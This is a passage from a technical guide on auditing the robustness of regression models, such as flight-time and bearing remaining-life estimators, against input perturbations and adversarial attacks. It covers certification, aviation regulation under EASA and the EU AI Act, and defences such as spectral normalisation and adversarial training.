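On the digits, with σ = 0.5, the smallest perturbation that an attack needed to exceed the tolerance was on average 3.4 times the size the proof guaranteed. This average excludes 18 images for which the attack reached its search limit.

The attack succeeded inside the supposedly safe region for two of the 100 images. Software has to estimate C and G from random samples, and the confidence intervals are only approximate for any finite sample. Zhang and Frank regard two errors as consistent with 95% confidence. An audit that allows 0.1% of flights to fail needs much more certainty, because at 95% confidence about 1,000 of 20,000 guarantees could be invalid.

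The guarantee covers only the smoothed model g, so a company that certifies g but deploys the original model T has no guarantee about the model in use. Deploying g means running T on thousands of noisy copies of the input for each estimate, which is practical for a small network. The auditor must also remeasure the error on clean data, because averaging changes the estimates.

That change can be large. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) used 20 noisy copies to smooth models that predict the paths of vehicles. For one model on data from German roundabouts, smoothing with the least position noise cut the average error under the strongest attack from 6.3 to 2.7 metres, but raised the error on clean data from 0.12 to 0.34 metres. Another model on the same roads became slightly more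 accurate on clean data when the noise was added to the vehicle's controls instead. These errors are measurements, so they don't prove a limit on the error that other attacks could cause.

Neither study tested tabular data. Adding noise to a one-hot column produces an invalid category, so an auditor would have to restrict the noise to continuous columns. The guarantee would cover only those columns. The auditor would also have to recalculate columns that depend on others in each noisy copy.

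### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate proves that no allowed perturbation moves the output by more than a stated amount, and it holds only for the perturbations in the specification. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users may take a "certified" model to be secure in general and neglect other protections. A certificate for distance errors of up to 10 km does not cover a clerk who types 1,010 instead of 1,100. The auditor can partly address this risk by proving limits for other faults as well. A verifier accepts any box, including one in which a single column covers every value the planning system would accept.

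Cullen and colleagues also point out that a wrong prediction can have a certificate. Their example is a classifier that always returns the same answer, which makes it stable but mostly wrong. Similarly, a flight-time model that always predicts 100 minutes has a Lipschitz constant of zero. This is a serious objection to certificates that limit only the output shift. It does not apply to a proof that limits the error against the recorded flight time, which an auditor has for every test row.

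In operation, the true value is unknown, and the row that reaches the model may already be perturbed. Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate cannot show whether this has happened. For regression, it can still bound the effect on the estimate. If the perturbation is within the budget, the correct row lies in the allowed set around the received row. If the output is proven to change by at most 1 minute across that set, the estimate is within 1 minute of what the model would have predicted from the correct row. This bound does not include the model's ordinary error.

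Another objection is that proofs around test rows do not cover the rows between them. A new flight will probably lie outside all 20,000 boxes. Kirov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet bounded the error from replacing a global requirement with local ones. However, if the test flights are a random sample and the proofs succeed for all 20,000, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.015% of similar flights would fail. This statistical argument no longer holds if the airline's routes or aircraft change.

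Collins has a stronger method for models with few inputs, described in a session published by MathWorks. It divides the entire input space into regions, so no point is left out, and tries to prove that the model's error stays below a threshold throughout each region, using smaller regions where necessary. But the number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives 1,000 regions for three inputs and 10 billion for ten. The method also needs a known correct answer, or reliable limits on it, at every point. That is realistic for a network that replaces a physics calculation, but not for one that learned flight times from records.

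Certificates can even help an intruder. Cullen and colleagues note that a certificate reveals where successful perturbations cannot be, which narrows the search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### Combining proofs and attacks

Ibn Khedher and colleagues recommend that engineers in industry try formal verification first, then use adversarial attacks if the model is too complex or has too many inputs to verify. If the attacks succeed, the engineers try to make the model more robust. Starting with verification makes sense when planning an audit, because engineers learn early whether a proof is realistic and whether a smaller network would be easier to verify.

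For individual rows, the opposite order, attack before proof, saves time. An attack takes a fraction of a second, and a row it breaks needs no proof. In the competition, NNV first searches for counterexamples by simulation, then tries rough proofs, and uses exact methods only if those fail.

An auditor of the flight-time estimator could likewise attack all 20,000 rows, then use linear bounds to prove as many of the surviving rows robust as possible. The slower branch-and-bound method would be needed only for the rest. If some rows are still undecided when time runs out, the auditor can attack them again with more steps and restarts. If one excessive error could cause an accident, any row that survives without a proof should count as a failure.

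## What a failed audit means for deployment

An audit measures errors in minutes or operating cycles, but the company has to decide whether to use the model. A 7-minute error might cause an airport to lose a landing slot, or it might make no difference. To judge an error, the auditor needs to know which decision uses the estimate, in which direction the error does harm, how long it lasts and what else would catch it. A model of a bearing's remaining useful life (RUL) illustrates all four.

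### From a wrong estimate to a failed bearing

Suppose that after every flight, an airline estimates how many more flights a bearing will last. Planners order a replacement the first time the estimate falls to 30 flights or fewer, and mechanics install it 10 flights later. When the estimates are right, the old bearing has 20 flights left when it is removed.

If every estimate is 15 flights too high, the order goes out when the bearing has 15 flights left, and mechanics remove it with 5 to spare. If every estimate is 25 too high, the order goes out with 5 flights left and the bearing fails before its replacement. The tolerance for overestimates is therefore 20 flights. Underestimates of 25 flights endanger nobody but waste 25 flights of use.

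Most errors, however, change no decision at all. The table shows the effect of a single wrong estimate when all the others are right.

| Flights left | Estimate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 200 | None, since both numbers are above 30 |
| 100 | 60 | None, for the same reason |
| 100 | 25 | Planners order the replacement 70 flights too early |
| 30 | 45 | Planners order the replacement one flight late |

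The largest overestimate in the table is harmless, but an auditor who applied the 20-flight tolerance to every row would count it as a failure. The tolerance for overestimates should apply only to bearings near the end of their lives. Underestimates should count as failures only if they lower the estimate to 30 or below.

The last two rows of the table also show that the duration of an error matters more when the estimate is too high. One low estimate is enough to waste a good bearing. For a bearing to fail in service, the estimate has to stay above 30 on 21 flights in a row while the true figure falls from 30 to 10, so the error has to grow from at least 1 flight to at least 21. A sporadic outlier can't produce that pattern, but a drifting or stuck sensor might.

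Planners could ignore isolated low estimates by waiting for three in a row before ordering. This would delay the order by two flights and cut the tolerance for overestimates from 20 flights to 18.

A row-by-row attack does not test for such a run of errors. As with any drift, the auditor should look for a single perturbation that keeps all 21 estimates above 30.

Finally, another check may catch the error. Suppose mechanics inspect the bearing every 25 flights and can see the wear once the bearing has 40 flights or fewer left. At least one inspection then falls between 40 and 10 flights before failure, early enough to order a replacement. The bearing fails only if the inspection also misses the wear.

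This protection has to be independent of the model's inputs. An alarm that uses the same vibration sensor as the model will share the sensor's drift, and a planner who sees only the estimate cannot tell when it is wrong. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It proposes that AI tools may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs, but that they should need qualification in proportion to the risk if people rely on those outputs in safety-related work without such checks.

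The auditor can now replace "3% of rows exceed the tolerance" with a description of the hazard that a safety engineer can use in a hazard analysis. For example, the auditor could write, "A bias within the vibration sensor's stated limits can keep the estimated remaining life above 30 flights until fewer than 10 remain. The bearing would then fail in service unless the 25-flight inspection found the wear."

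### The 2020 attacks on engine-life models

In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, Mode and Hoque (2020) ran an early test of this kind on models that predict jet-engine life. They described it as the first study of adversarial attacks in this field. They trained a convolutional network (CNN) and two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), which process readings in time order. The training data were readings from 14 sensors in C-MAPSS, NASA's simulation of turbofan engines that run until they fail.

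One attack was the one-step fast gradient sign method, and the other took 100 smaller steps. Both could change each normalised sensor reading by up to 0.3. The table gives the root-mean-square error over 37 test engines. The errors under attack are calculated from the percentage increases that Mode and Hoque report.

| Model | No attack | One step | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.9 | 26.2 | 39.1 |
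| LSTM | 5.8 | 19.5 | 32.1 |
| GRU | 5.8 | 17.0 | 31.5 |

For engine 4, the CNN predicted a remaining life of 132 cycles without an attack, 97 after the one-step attack (a fall of 26.5%) and 78 after the 100-step attack (a fall of 40.9%). The paper gives these figures in hours, although the data count operating cycles. Neither attack would have changed the outcome under the bearing example's 30-flight rule, because both predictions stayed well above 30.

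The example of an overestimate, the dangerous kind of error, is less reliable. The prediction rises from 125 to 176 and 250, increases of 41% and 100%, but the paper reports 14% and 20%. It also numbers the engine 33 before the attack and 9 after it, so the three predictions may not be for the same engine.

The GRU's estimate for engine 17 stayed almost constant for the first 104 cycles under the one-step attack and the first 129 under the 100-step attack, and only then began to fall. Mode and Hoque point out that an engineer who saw this would think the engine was healthy and might decide it needed no maintenance.

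Sensor faults are unlikely to reproduce these attacks. Each network reads the last 80 or 100 cycles from 14 sensors, so an attacker could change at least 1,120 readings independently. A miscalibrated sensor repeats roughly the same error in every cycle, so miscalibrating all 14 would produce only about 14 different errors. The attacks also allow large changes. If the normalised scale ran from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.3 would let every reading be wrong by up to 30% of its range.

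The results therefore apply mainly to an intruder who can rewrite the recorded data. Mode and Hoque describe someone attaching a device to the aircraft's CAN bus, a network that connects on-board equipment. They cite a US government alert that such a device could inject false readings. The intruder might not need access to the model, since perturbations calculated on the CNN raised the GRU's error from 5.8 to 12.2 in a one-step attack and to 24.1 in a 100-step attack.

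More recent tests limit input changes in ways that better fit sensor faults. In the 2025 verification competition, the problems based on the Collins bearing networks let only a few inputs change. Brandt and colleagues' 2026 fault catalogue, though for a different kind of model, disturbs one sensor at a time. An auditor of an RUL model should start from limits like these and keep the 2020 attacks as a test for tampering.

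### The objection that the worst case never happens

A project manager may accept all of this and still object that the worst input is extremely unlikely to arise by chance and that nobody is tampering with the sensors. Windmann and colleagues made a similar argument when they left adversarial attacks out of their robustness card.

A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose 14 sensors are each wrong by their full limit, with each error independent and equally likely to push the estimate up or down. The chance that all 14 push it up is 1 in 2¹⁴, or 1 in 16,384. If some errors are smaller than the limit, a combined push of the same size is even less likely. In the heat-exchanger tests, too, random noise rarely caused the failures that the attack found.

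Several sensors can drift together because they often share a power supply, a calibration procedure or a hot compartment. The calculation above doesn't cover this case, since it assumes independent errors. Suppose a power supply fault makes three sensors read high by their full limits. The table shows how much each error changes an RUL estimate, in flights, for two invented models.

| Model | Sensor A | Sensor B | Sensor C | All three read high | Worst case |
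|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | +5 | +3 | +14 | +14 |
| 2 | +6 | −5 | +3 | +4 | +14 |

For model 1, the power-supply fault is the worst case, so the worst case is as likely as the fault. For model 2, the same fault adds only 4 flights because its effects partly cancel. Shared drift therefore shows that worst cases can happen, but not that a particular one will. The auditor can check whether a particular worst case could happen by listing the shared causes and calculating the effect of each.

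The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. This establishes that a capable attacker may falsify sensor data to cause physical damage, but it is not evidence that anyone has attacked a learned RUL model. Mode and Hoque also cite a 200% rise in cyber-threats against businesses, but that figure covers threats of every kind, not falsified sensor readings specifically.

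An intruder who can alter the readings may also have easier options, such as changing the estimate itself in the maintenance database. The company should check whether such attacks are possible before spending much to make the model resist tampering. If they are, a more robust model would offer little protection.

A steep response can be a defect in itself. If a tiny change in one temperature adds 40 flights to a bearing's estimated life, and no physical process could cause that, the model is wrong at that point even if it never receives that row. The same steepness may also distort the estimates for ordinary rows nearby. Showing that the response is a defect doesn't require assuming that inputs will drift or that an intruder will alter them, but it does require comparing the model's response with the real one.

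Suppose the scale in the 2020 engine study ran from 0 to 1 and a sensor moved steadily from one end to the other as the engine wore out. A change of 0.3, the study's budget, would then equal the sensor's change over almost a third of the engine's life, and a good model should react strongly to it. A large shift in the estimate under that budget is therefore not evidence of a defect unless the auditor can show that the model reacts more strongly than the engine's condition would justify.

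### What an audit says about probability

None of these replies turns the exceedance rate into a probability of failure. An attack that breaks the estimates for 10% of bearings does not mean that 10% of bearings will fail. To estimate that probability, the auditor also needs figures from maintenance records and sensor manufacturers. The table uses invented values.

| Factor | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
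| Bearings whose sensors develop a shared drift each year | 1 in 200 | Maintenance records |
| Share of those drifts that raise the estimate | 1 in 2 | Sensor manufacturer |
| Share of those bearings whose replacement would come too late | 1 in 10 | Audit, using that drift as the perturbation |
| Share of those cases that the inspection misses | 1 in 20 | Inspection trials |

Multiplying the four values gives about 1 failure per 80,000 bearings a year. Only the third value comes from the audit, and it is valid only if the auditor tested that drift. An unrestricted attack would have given a higher value, because it can move each sensor in the direction that does the most harm.

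For tampering, the second factor becomes 1 because the intruder chooses the direction. The first factor would be the probability of an attack, which is hard to estimate from past records. Security engineers therefore usually judge how much access and skill an attack requires instead of estimating its frequency.

A failed audit can still set an upper limit on the failure rate. If the perturbations in service stay within the budget and the test rows are representative, the share of estimates beyond the tolerance can't be higher than the share of test rows on which some allowed perturbation pushes the estimate beyond it. In the earlier flight-time example, with 14 failures and 26 unproven flights, the upper limit is 0.2%, before allowing for the uncertainty from testing a sample. The audit doesn't give a minimum, because the perturbations that caused the 14 failures may never occur in service.

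### Five possible verdicts

The pass criterion determines whether the model met the specification. The company must then choose what to do with the model, and the table gives an example of each choice. The examples use the flight-time specification, which allows 20 failures in 20,000 flights.

| Verdict | When it is appropriate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The model passes even if every undecided row counts as a failure | Attacks break 14 flights and 4 are unproven |
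| Accept with restrictions | The failures belong to conditions or uses that the company can give up | Only long flights fail |
| Repair | The failures have a cause that developers can change | The estimate depends too heavily on one column |
| Reject | The model is too inaccurate even without perturbations, or no affordable repair would be enough | The average clean error is 8 minutes |
| Undecided | The limit lies between the failures found and the failures that remain possible | Attacks break 14 flights and 26 are unproven |

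After a failed audit, a company can restrict the model to part of its operating domain. If the model fails only on long flights, the company could use it only for short ones. If the auditor chose the boundary between short and long after seeing the failures, the auditor should confirm the result on a new set of short flights.

A restriction can also limit how the model's output is used. The airline could let the RUL model bring a replacement forward but never postpone it beyond the existing schedule. An overestimate would then, at worst, leave that schedule in place. But if the airline bought the model to keep bearings in service longer, the restriction removes much of its value.

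**Repair** may mean changing the model or adding checks on its inputs. Before asking for a better model, the auditor should determine whether a perfect one would have passed. If it would have failed too, as with the distance that was 60 km too high, the planning system needs an input check.

The auditor should not change an "undecided" result to "accept" just to meet a deadline. The auditor can spend more time on proofs and attacks, or the company can use the model under restrictions that make the undecided rows harmless. In the RUL example, undecided rows with more than 100 flights left matter much less than those with about 30, so the auditor should work on the latter first.

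The company should record who accepted any remaining risk and for which version of the model. The audit's verdict no longer applies if developers retrain the model, planners use its estimates for another purpose, or engineers fit a less accurate sensor.

### What assessors ask for

In aviation, an authority may have to review the company's verdict. EASA suggests questions for early discussions between authorities and applicants. The table pairs the questions most relevant to an audit with evidence the auditor could provide.

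| Question, shortened | Evidence from the audit |
|---|---|
| What decision may the system influence, and what should nobody use it for? | The rule that turns an estimate into an action, and the list of excluded uses |
| Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions? | Clean errors, errors under each type of fault, and results by operating regime |
| How does the evidence connect to the safety assessment? | The hazard description and the calculation behind the tolerance |
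| Is the human role realistic in abnormal operations? | What the planner can see besides the estimate |
| How will the operator detect drift and declining performance? | The sensor limits that the audit assumed |
| What can the authority review directly, and what needs an independent assessment? | The model, test rows and attack code, so that someone else can repeat the search |

After deployment, the audit's results hold only while sensor errors stay within the limits used in the audit, so each limit in the budget becomes a maintenance requirement. For example, if the limit for speed readings was an error of 10 km/h, someone has to check the speed sensors often enough to notice a larger one.

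EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. A company that uses flight-time estimates to plan catering would need much less evidence than one that uses RUL estimates to postpone engine work.

An assessor should examine the specification before the results. The company usually chooses its own perturbation budget, tolerance and pass criterion, so it could pass by choosing easy ones. The assessor can ask for the sensor data sheets used to set the budget, the date the company fixed the tolerance, and any earlier versions of the specification.

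### EASA's proposed rules

European regulators are still writing the aviation rules that would require such evidence. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The specifications respond to the high-risk requirements in the EU's AI Act.

The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. An RUL model that advises maintenance planners would probably count as assistance. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA would classify systems by how much authority they have and adjust the assurance requirements according to each system's effect on safety.

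*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (AIN, 2025) gave 2026 as the planned date, but the proposal had not appeared by September. Until EASA finishes this process, applicants can use the first proposal as a guide to future requirements but have no final text to comply with.

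EASA's summary of NPA 2025-07 mentions no numerical threshold for robustness. A framework for all of aviation could hardly set a useful one, because 20 flights of bearing life can't be compared with 4 minutes of flying time.

### Stability and robustness in EASA's guidance

Until formal rules are available, applicants can use EASA's concept paper on machine learning to prepare for approval. EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024 and says that it offers usable objectives but not definitive or detailed guidance.

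Like the EASA–Collins bearing project, the concept paper separates stability (small changes around normal inputs) from robustness (adverse conditions). Applicants should verify both properties on the trained model and again on the version that runs in service, because converting a model to run on different hardware can change its outputs. The evidence should also cover the whole operating domain. One suggested method divides that domain into small boxes and checks the data and the model's stability in each.

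EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways to meet these objectives. In the project's 2024 summary report, *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues note that EASA's idea of robustness includes edge cases, outliers and even adversarial inputs. Other documents, including the ISO/IEC standards, can define the term differently, so an audit report should define "robust" before using it.

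The project used numerical targets for ordinary performance in particular applications, including a 10% word error rate for transcribing air traffic control and 95% accuracy for detecting aircraft damage. For robustness, Galibert and colleagues say only that a model should be "acceptably robust" to corrupted or noisy data.

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It adds coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which a human may be remote or absent. These additions matter little for a model that estimates one number for a planner, so Issue 02 remains the more relevant guide for the audits described here.

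### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to keep it throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*).

The article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and backups or fail-safe plans can help. Systems must also resist unauthorised people who try to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, this protection must include measures against adversarial examples, which the article defines as inputs designed to make the model err.

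Article 15 sets no numerical threshold, but it calls for the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. In the instructions for use, providers must state their system's accuracy and the metrics they used, but this duty does not mention robustness. A provider could therefore publish a low clean error and leave out the error under attack, unless another rule requires disclosure.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's application dates. Most high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. High-risk uses listed in Annex III now have until 2 December 2027, and high-risk AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

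The applicable rules depend on the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* keeps aviation under its own system of approval and enforcement. When the Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Machinery has also moved to its own regime, and the Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The table shows what this probably means for four industrial models.

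| Model | Probable treatment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| RUL model that serves as a safety component in an aircraft | Aviation rules that take Article 15 into account | Depends on the new aviation rules |
| Model that triggers a safety stop in an industrial machine | Machinery rules with equivalent requirements | 2 August 2028 |
| Model that prevents dangerous faults in an electricity network | AI Act applies directly | 2 December 2027 |
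| Model that predicts a power plant's output to increase profit | Not high-risk | None |

The last model is not covered because the 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as optimising performance or making services more efficient do not qualify.

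The legal category therefore depends heavily on the model's stated purpose. A flight-time estimator that only assigns landing slots is probably an efficiency tool. An RUL model could fall into either category, depending on whether its provider presents it as a way to prevent failures or to save on spare parts. The bearing can fail in both cases, so the legal category is a poor basis for deciding whether an audit is worthwhile.

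### Technical standards

Technical standards could eventually make "an appropriate level" testable. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system is presumed to comply with a requirement if it follows the relevant harmonised standard, a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research reports that by October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. There was therefore no harmonised standard for robustness.

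ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. These parts give an auditor a recognised procedure and vocabulary, but the user must set the acceptable limits. Part 2 covers only neural networks, so an auditor of a tree ensemble would have to borrow its procedure.

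Aviation engineers from EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, and SAE, an international engineering association, are also jointly writing a standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. It was still in development when Dmitrii Kirov of Collins Aerospace described it for a 2026 conference. In *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov expects formal methods to play a large part in safety assurance.

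Article 15 and ISO/IEC 24029 leave the limits open, so a company has to show how it calculated its tolerance. For the bearing, it has to document the 30-flight order rule, the 10 flights needed for a replacement and the resulting 20-flight tolerance. If mechanics later need 15 flights to fit a replacement, the tolerance falls to 15 and the auditor has to check the results again.

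## Changing the model or its surroundings and testing again

If a model fails its audit, its developers can retrain it so that its estimates change less when its inputs change. The company can also keep the model as it is and add checks that stop bad inputs or bad estimates from causing harm. Either fix can introduce new failures, so the auditor has to test the changed system again.

### Spectral normalisation

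A neural network's output can never change faster than the product of its layers' spectral norms. Spectral normalisation keeps this product at or below a chosen target L during training:

1. Choose L, the largest output change to allow per unit of scaled input change.
2. Give each of the m layers a limit equal to the m-th root of L.
3. After each training step, estimate every layer's norm.
4. If a norm exceeds the limit, multiply all of that layer's weights by the limit divided by the norm.
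5. Continue training, so that the network learns to fit the data within the limits.

With L = 8 and three layers, each layer's limit is 2, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Suppose a training step leaves the layers with norms of 5, 3 and 1.5, whose product is 22.5. The software multiplies the first layer's weights by 2/5 and the second layer's by 2/3, and does not change the third layer's. The product is now 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6, so an input change of scaled length 0.1 can shift the output by at most 0.6.

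The software usually estimates each norm by power iteration. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weight matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction that the matrix stretches most. After a few rounds the estimate can still be slightly too low, so developers should calculate the norms exactly before they quote L as a proven limit. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, also describes a milder method that adds the squared norms to the training loss, which discourages steepness but doesn't guarantee a particular limit.

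Rescaling a whole layer also weakens responses that were never too steep. If a layer stretches one direction by a factor of 5 and another by a factor of 1, normalising it to a maximum of 2 changes these factors to 2 and 0.4. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) tests alternatives, including a hard cap, which would reduce the 5 to 2 and leave the 1 unchanged.

The equal split between layers is only for convenience, since norms of 4, 2 and 1 would also meet the target of 8. In deep networks, it makes the limit on each layer tight. The flight-time network has 11 layers of weights, so L = 8 would limit each layer's norm to 1.21. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) describes a way to train deep networks under a certified limit for the whole network instead.

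### Choosing the target

The target must allow the output to change as much as it correctly should when the inputs change. For example, suppose a simple model estimates flight time from distance and speed alone, for flights of up to 3,000 km at about 800 km/h. The error limits are 10 km for distance and 10 km/h for speed, and each counts as one unit of input change.

| Flight | Correct change per unit of distance | Correct change per unit of speed | Length of the gradient |
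|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 km | 0.75 min | 1.03 min | 1.27 |
| 3,000 km | 0.75 min | 2.81 min | 2.91 |

If L is below 2.91, the model responds too weakly on the longest flights. But when both inputs are wrong by their full limits, L = 2.91 allows a shift of 2.91 × √2 = 4.1 minutes on every flight. That exceeds the 4-minute tolerance for overestimates, even though a correct model would shift by only 1.8 minutes on the short flight. No single value of L is both high enough for accuracy and low enough to prove that the model passes. Developers can still use spectral normalisation to remove unnecessary steepness, and the auditor can then prove a separate limit for each row.

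### What spectral normalisation achieved

Gupta and colleagues retrained their four networks with spectral normalisation and attacked them again with p = 2.

| Data | δ | Output shift, ordinary training | Output shift, spectral normalisation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.017 | 86% |
| Abalone | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 69% |
| Flights | 0.1 | 0.0118 | 0.0091 | 23% |
| Power plant | 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0039 | 3% |

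Doubling the budgets gave similar reductions. For abalone at δ = 0.1, for example, the shift fell from 0.72 to 0.23.

The power-plant network probably had little unnecessary steepness to remove. A shift of 0.0040 at δ = 0.1 corresponds to an average slope of 0.04 per standard deviation of input, or about 20 MW if the output was divided by its maximum. The plant's output varies by about 75 MW. A model that covers this range while its inputs move through four standard deviations needs a slope of about 19 MW per standard deviation, which is close to the network's slope.

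The published comparison omits the clean error, so the large reductions are hard to judge. Even a useless model that always predicts the same value has an output shift of zero. For the flights, the study's percentage measure, which falls when the clean error rises, suggests that accuracy suffered. The measure fell from 0.91 to 0.49, while the output shift fell by less than a quarter. If every flight had the same clean error and the attack always pushed the estimate away from the truth, the clean error would have roughly doubled. Real errors vary between flights, so this is only weak evidence that accuracy fell.

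The team's follow-up study does report clean errors, and it compares spectral normalisation with another way of retraining.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it and teach it to give the right answer on the attacked rows. The aim is to find the weights that minimise the average, over all training rows, of

max (T(x + e) − y)² over every e within the budget

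For a linear model with p = 2, this maximum equals (|T(x) − y| + δ‖g‖₂)², where g is the scaled gradient, so training lowers both the clean error and the slope. For a neural network, developers have to search for the maximum and repeat the search after each training step, because the step changes the gradient.

*Multivariate Lipschitz Analysis of the Stability of Neural Networks* (Gupta, Kaakai and colleagues, 2022) used the team's one-step attack for adversarial training. After each pass through the training data, the team attacked the current model and added the altered rows to the data for the next pass. On the flight data, the attack changed only the five inputs to which the model was most sensitive, because changing every input worked no better.

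Attacked rows normally keep their original true values. This is correct for recording errors, but it would teach a model to ignore real changes, such as a longer route. Ducoffe lists data augmentation that transforms both the input and the output as an option for surrogate networks. For Paris–Rome, developers could add a copy of the row with 10 km more distance and 0.75 minutes more flight time.

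The table gives the follow-up study's Lipschitz limits and clean errors.

| Data | Limit: ordinary | Limit: spectral | Limit: adversarial | Clean error: ordinary | Clean error: spectral | Clean error: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.0070 | 0.0066 | 0.0068 |
| Fuel economy | 2.75 | 0.76 | 1.84 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.042 |
| House prices | 18.6 | 8.1 | 16.5 | 2.45 | 2.96 | 2.35 |
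| Flights | 45.5 | 16.6 | 34.3 | 496 s | 479 s | 495 s |

Spectral normalisation lowered the limits by 57 to 72%, and adversarial training lowered them by 11 to 44%. Gupta, Kaakai and colleagues conclude that their adversarial training was less efficient overall. However, the comparison favours spectral normalisation because it directly restricts the quantity that the limit measures. Adversarial training flattens the model only around the training rows, while the limit covers every possible input. The study doesn't report the models' errors under attack, so it doesn't show which method protects ordinary rows better.

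On the power-plant data, the limit fell by 62% in the follow-up, but the output shift had fallen by only 3% in the 2021 study. Even the lower limit of 0.25 is about six times the average slope of 0.04, so the limit could fall a long way without affecting the test rows.

Spectral normalisation slightly improved the clean error on three data sets, perhaps because a flatter network fits less of the noise in its training data. On house prices, it raised the error by 21%. The study shows one network for each method, so small differences, such as that between 496 and 479 seconds, could come from the random starting weights.

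Other results also show a loss of accuracy. In slides on networks that replace a heat simulation, Novello (2024) reports that a Lipschitz-constrained network had about 1.5 times the mean squared error of an ordinary one, so its root-mean-square error was about 24% larger. Arce and colleagues gained more robustness and lost less accuracy with adversarial training on wine data. Their best defended network had a root-mean-square error of 0.79 on clean data, compared with 0.75 for the undefended network. Under the worst attack, its error rose only to 0.96, while the undefended network's exceeded 15.

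### Penalising instability

An earlier method trains a model to give similar estimates for similar rows, using a "stability" penalty that Nguyen and Raff designed for regression in 2018. During training, the software makes 100 random changes to a row and measures how far each one shifts the output. If a shift is larger than the difference between the row's true value and that of its nearest neighbour in the training data, the software adds the square of the shift to the training loss.

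Suppose a flight takes 110 minutes and the most similar flight takes 113. A random change that shifts the estimate by 2 minutes adds no penalty, because a 3-minute difference between such flights is normal. A change that shifts it by 5 minutes adds a penalty of 25. The size of the random changes depends on the distance to the most similar flight, so the penalty covers smaller areas where the data are dense.

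Nguyen and Raff tested small networks with one hidden layer against a ten-step attack with p = ∞ and δ = 0.1. The table gives mean squared errors for five of their six tasks, averaged over six training runs.

| Task | Clean, no defence | Clean, with penalty | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 14.7 | 14.8 | 48.9 | 25.0 |
| Position of CT scan slices | 94 | 145 | 522 | 321 |
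| Number of murders | 1,840 | 252 | 2,010 | 287 |
| Wear of a ship's compressor | 0.00034 | 0.00031 | 0.0173 | 0.0118 |
| Wear of a ship's turbine | 0.00014 | 0.00016 | 0.0132 | 0.0127 |

The house-price result is the clearest success, since the error under attack halved with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. On the CT data, the penalty improved robustness but reduced accuracy. For murders, the error under attack fell sevenfold, but the clean error fell just as much, so the undefended network was mainly a poor fit.

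The penalty helped less on the two maintenance tasks, which are closest to industrial use. The turbine model improved by 0.0005, far less than the standard deviation of about 0.0045 between training runs. The compressor model improved more, but its typical error under attack was still about six times its clean error. Random changes rarely point in the worst direction, and Nguyen and Raff acknowledge that their penalty may not adequately cover the region where adversarial examples lie.

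In *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025) treat robust regression as a game. They train a linear model while a simulated adversary alters some of the training rows to obtain higher estimates, within a similarity limit that keeps the rows plausible. On wine and house-price data, the model did best when the adversary controlled just one or two rows. With many more, its error rose to about that of ordinary regression. Training against an unrealistically strong adversary can therefore remove the benefit of robust training, so the adversary's budget should come from the audit's specification.

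### Checks and changes outside the model

When even a perfect model would fail, changing the surrounding system may be cheaper and more effective than retraining. The table gives examples of what each change catches and misses.

| Change | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a fragile column | Errors that reach the model only through that column | The same error arriving through a related column |
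| Add a second sensor | A fault in one sensor | Drift that affects both |
| Range check | 11,000 km typed instead of 1,100 | 1,010 km typed instead of 1,100 |
| Consistency check | 1,010 km, which is shorter than the direct route | 1,190 km, which could be a detour |
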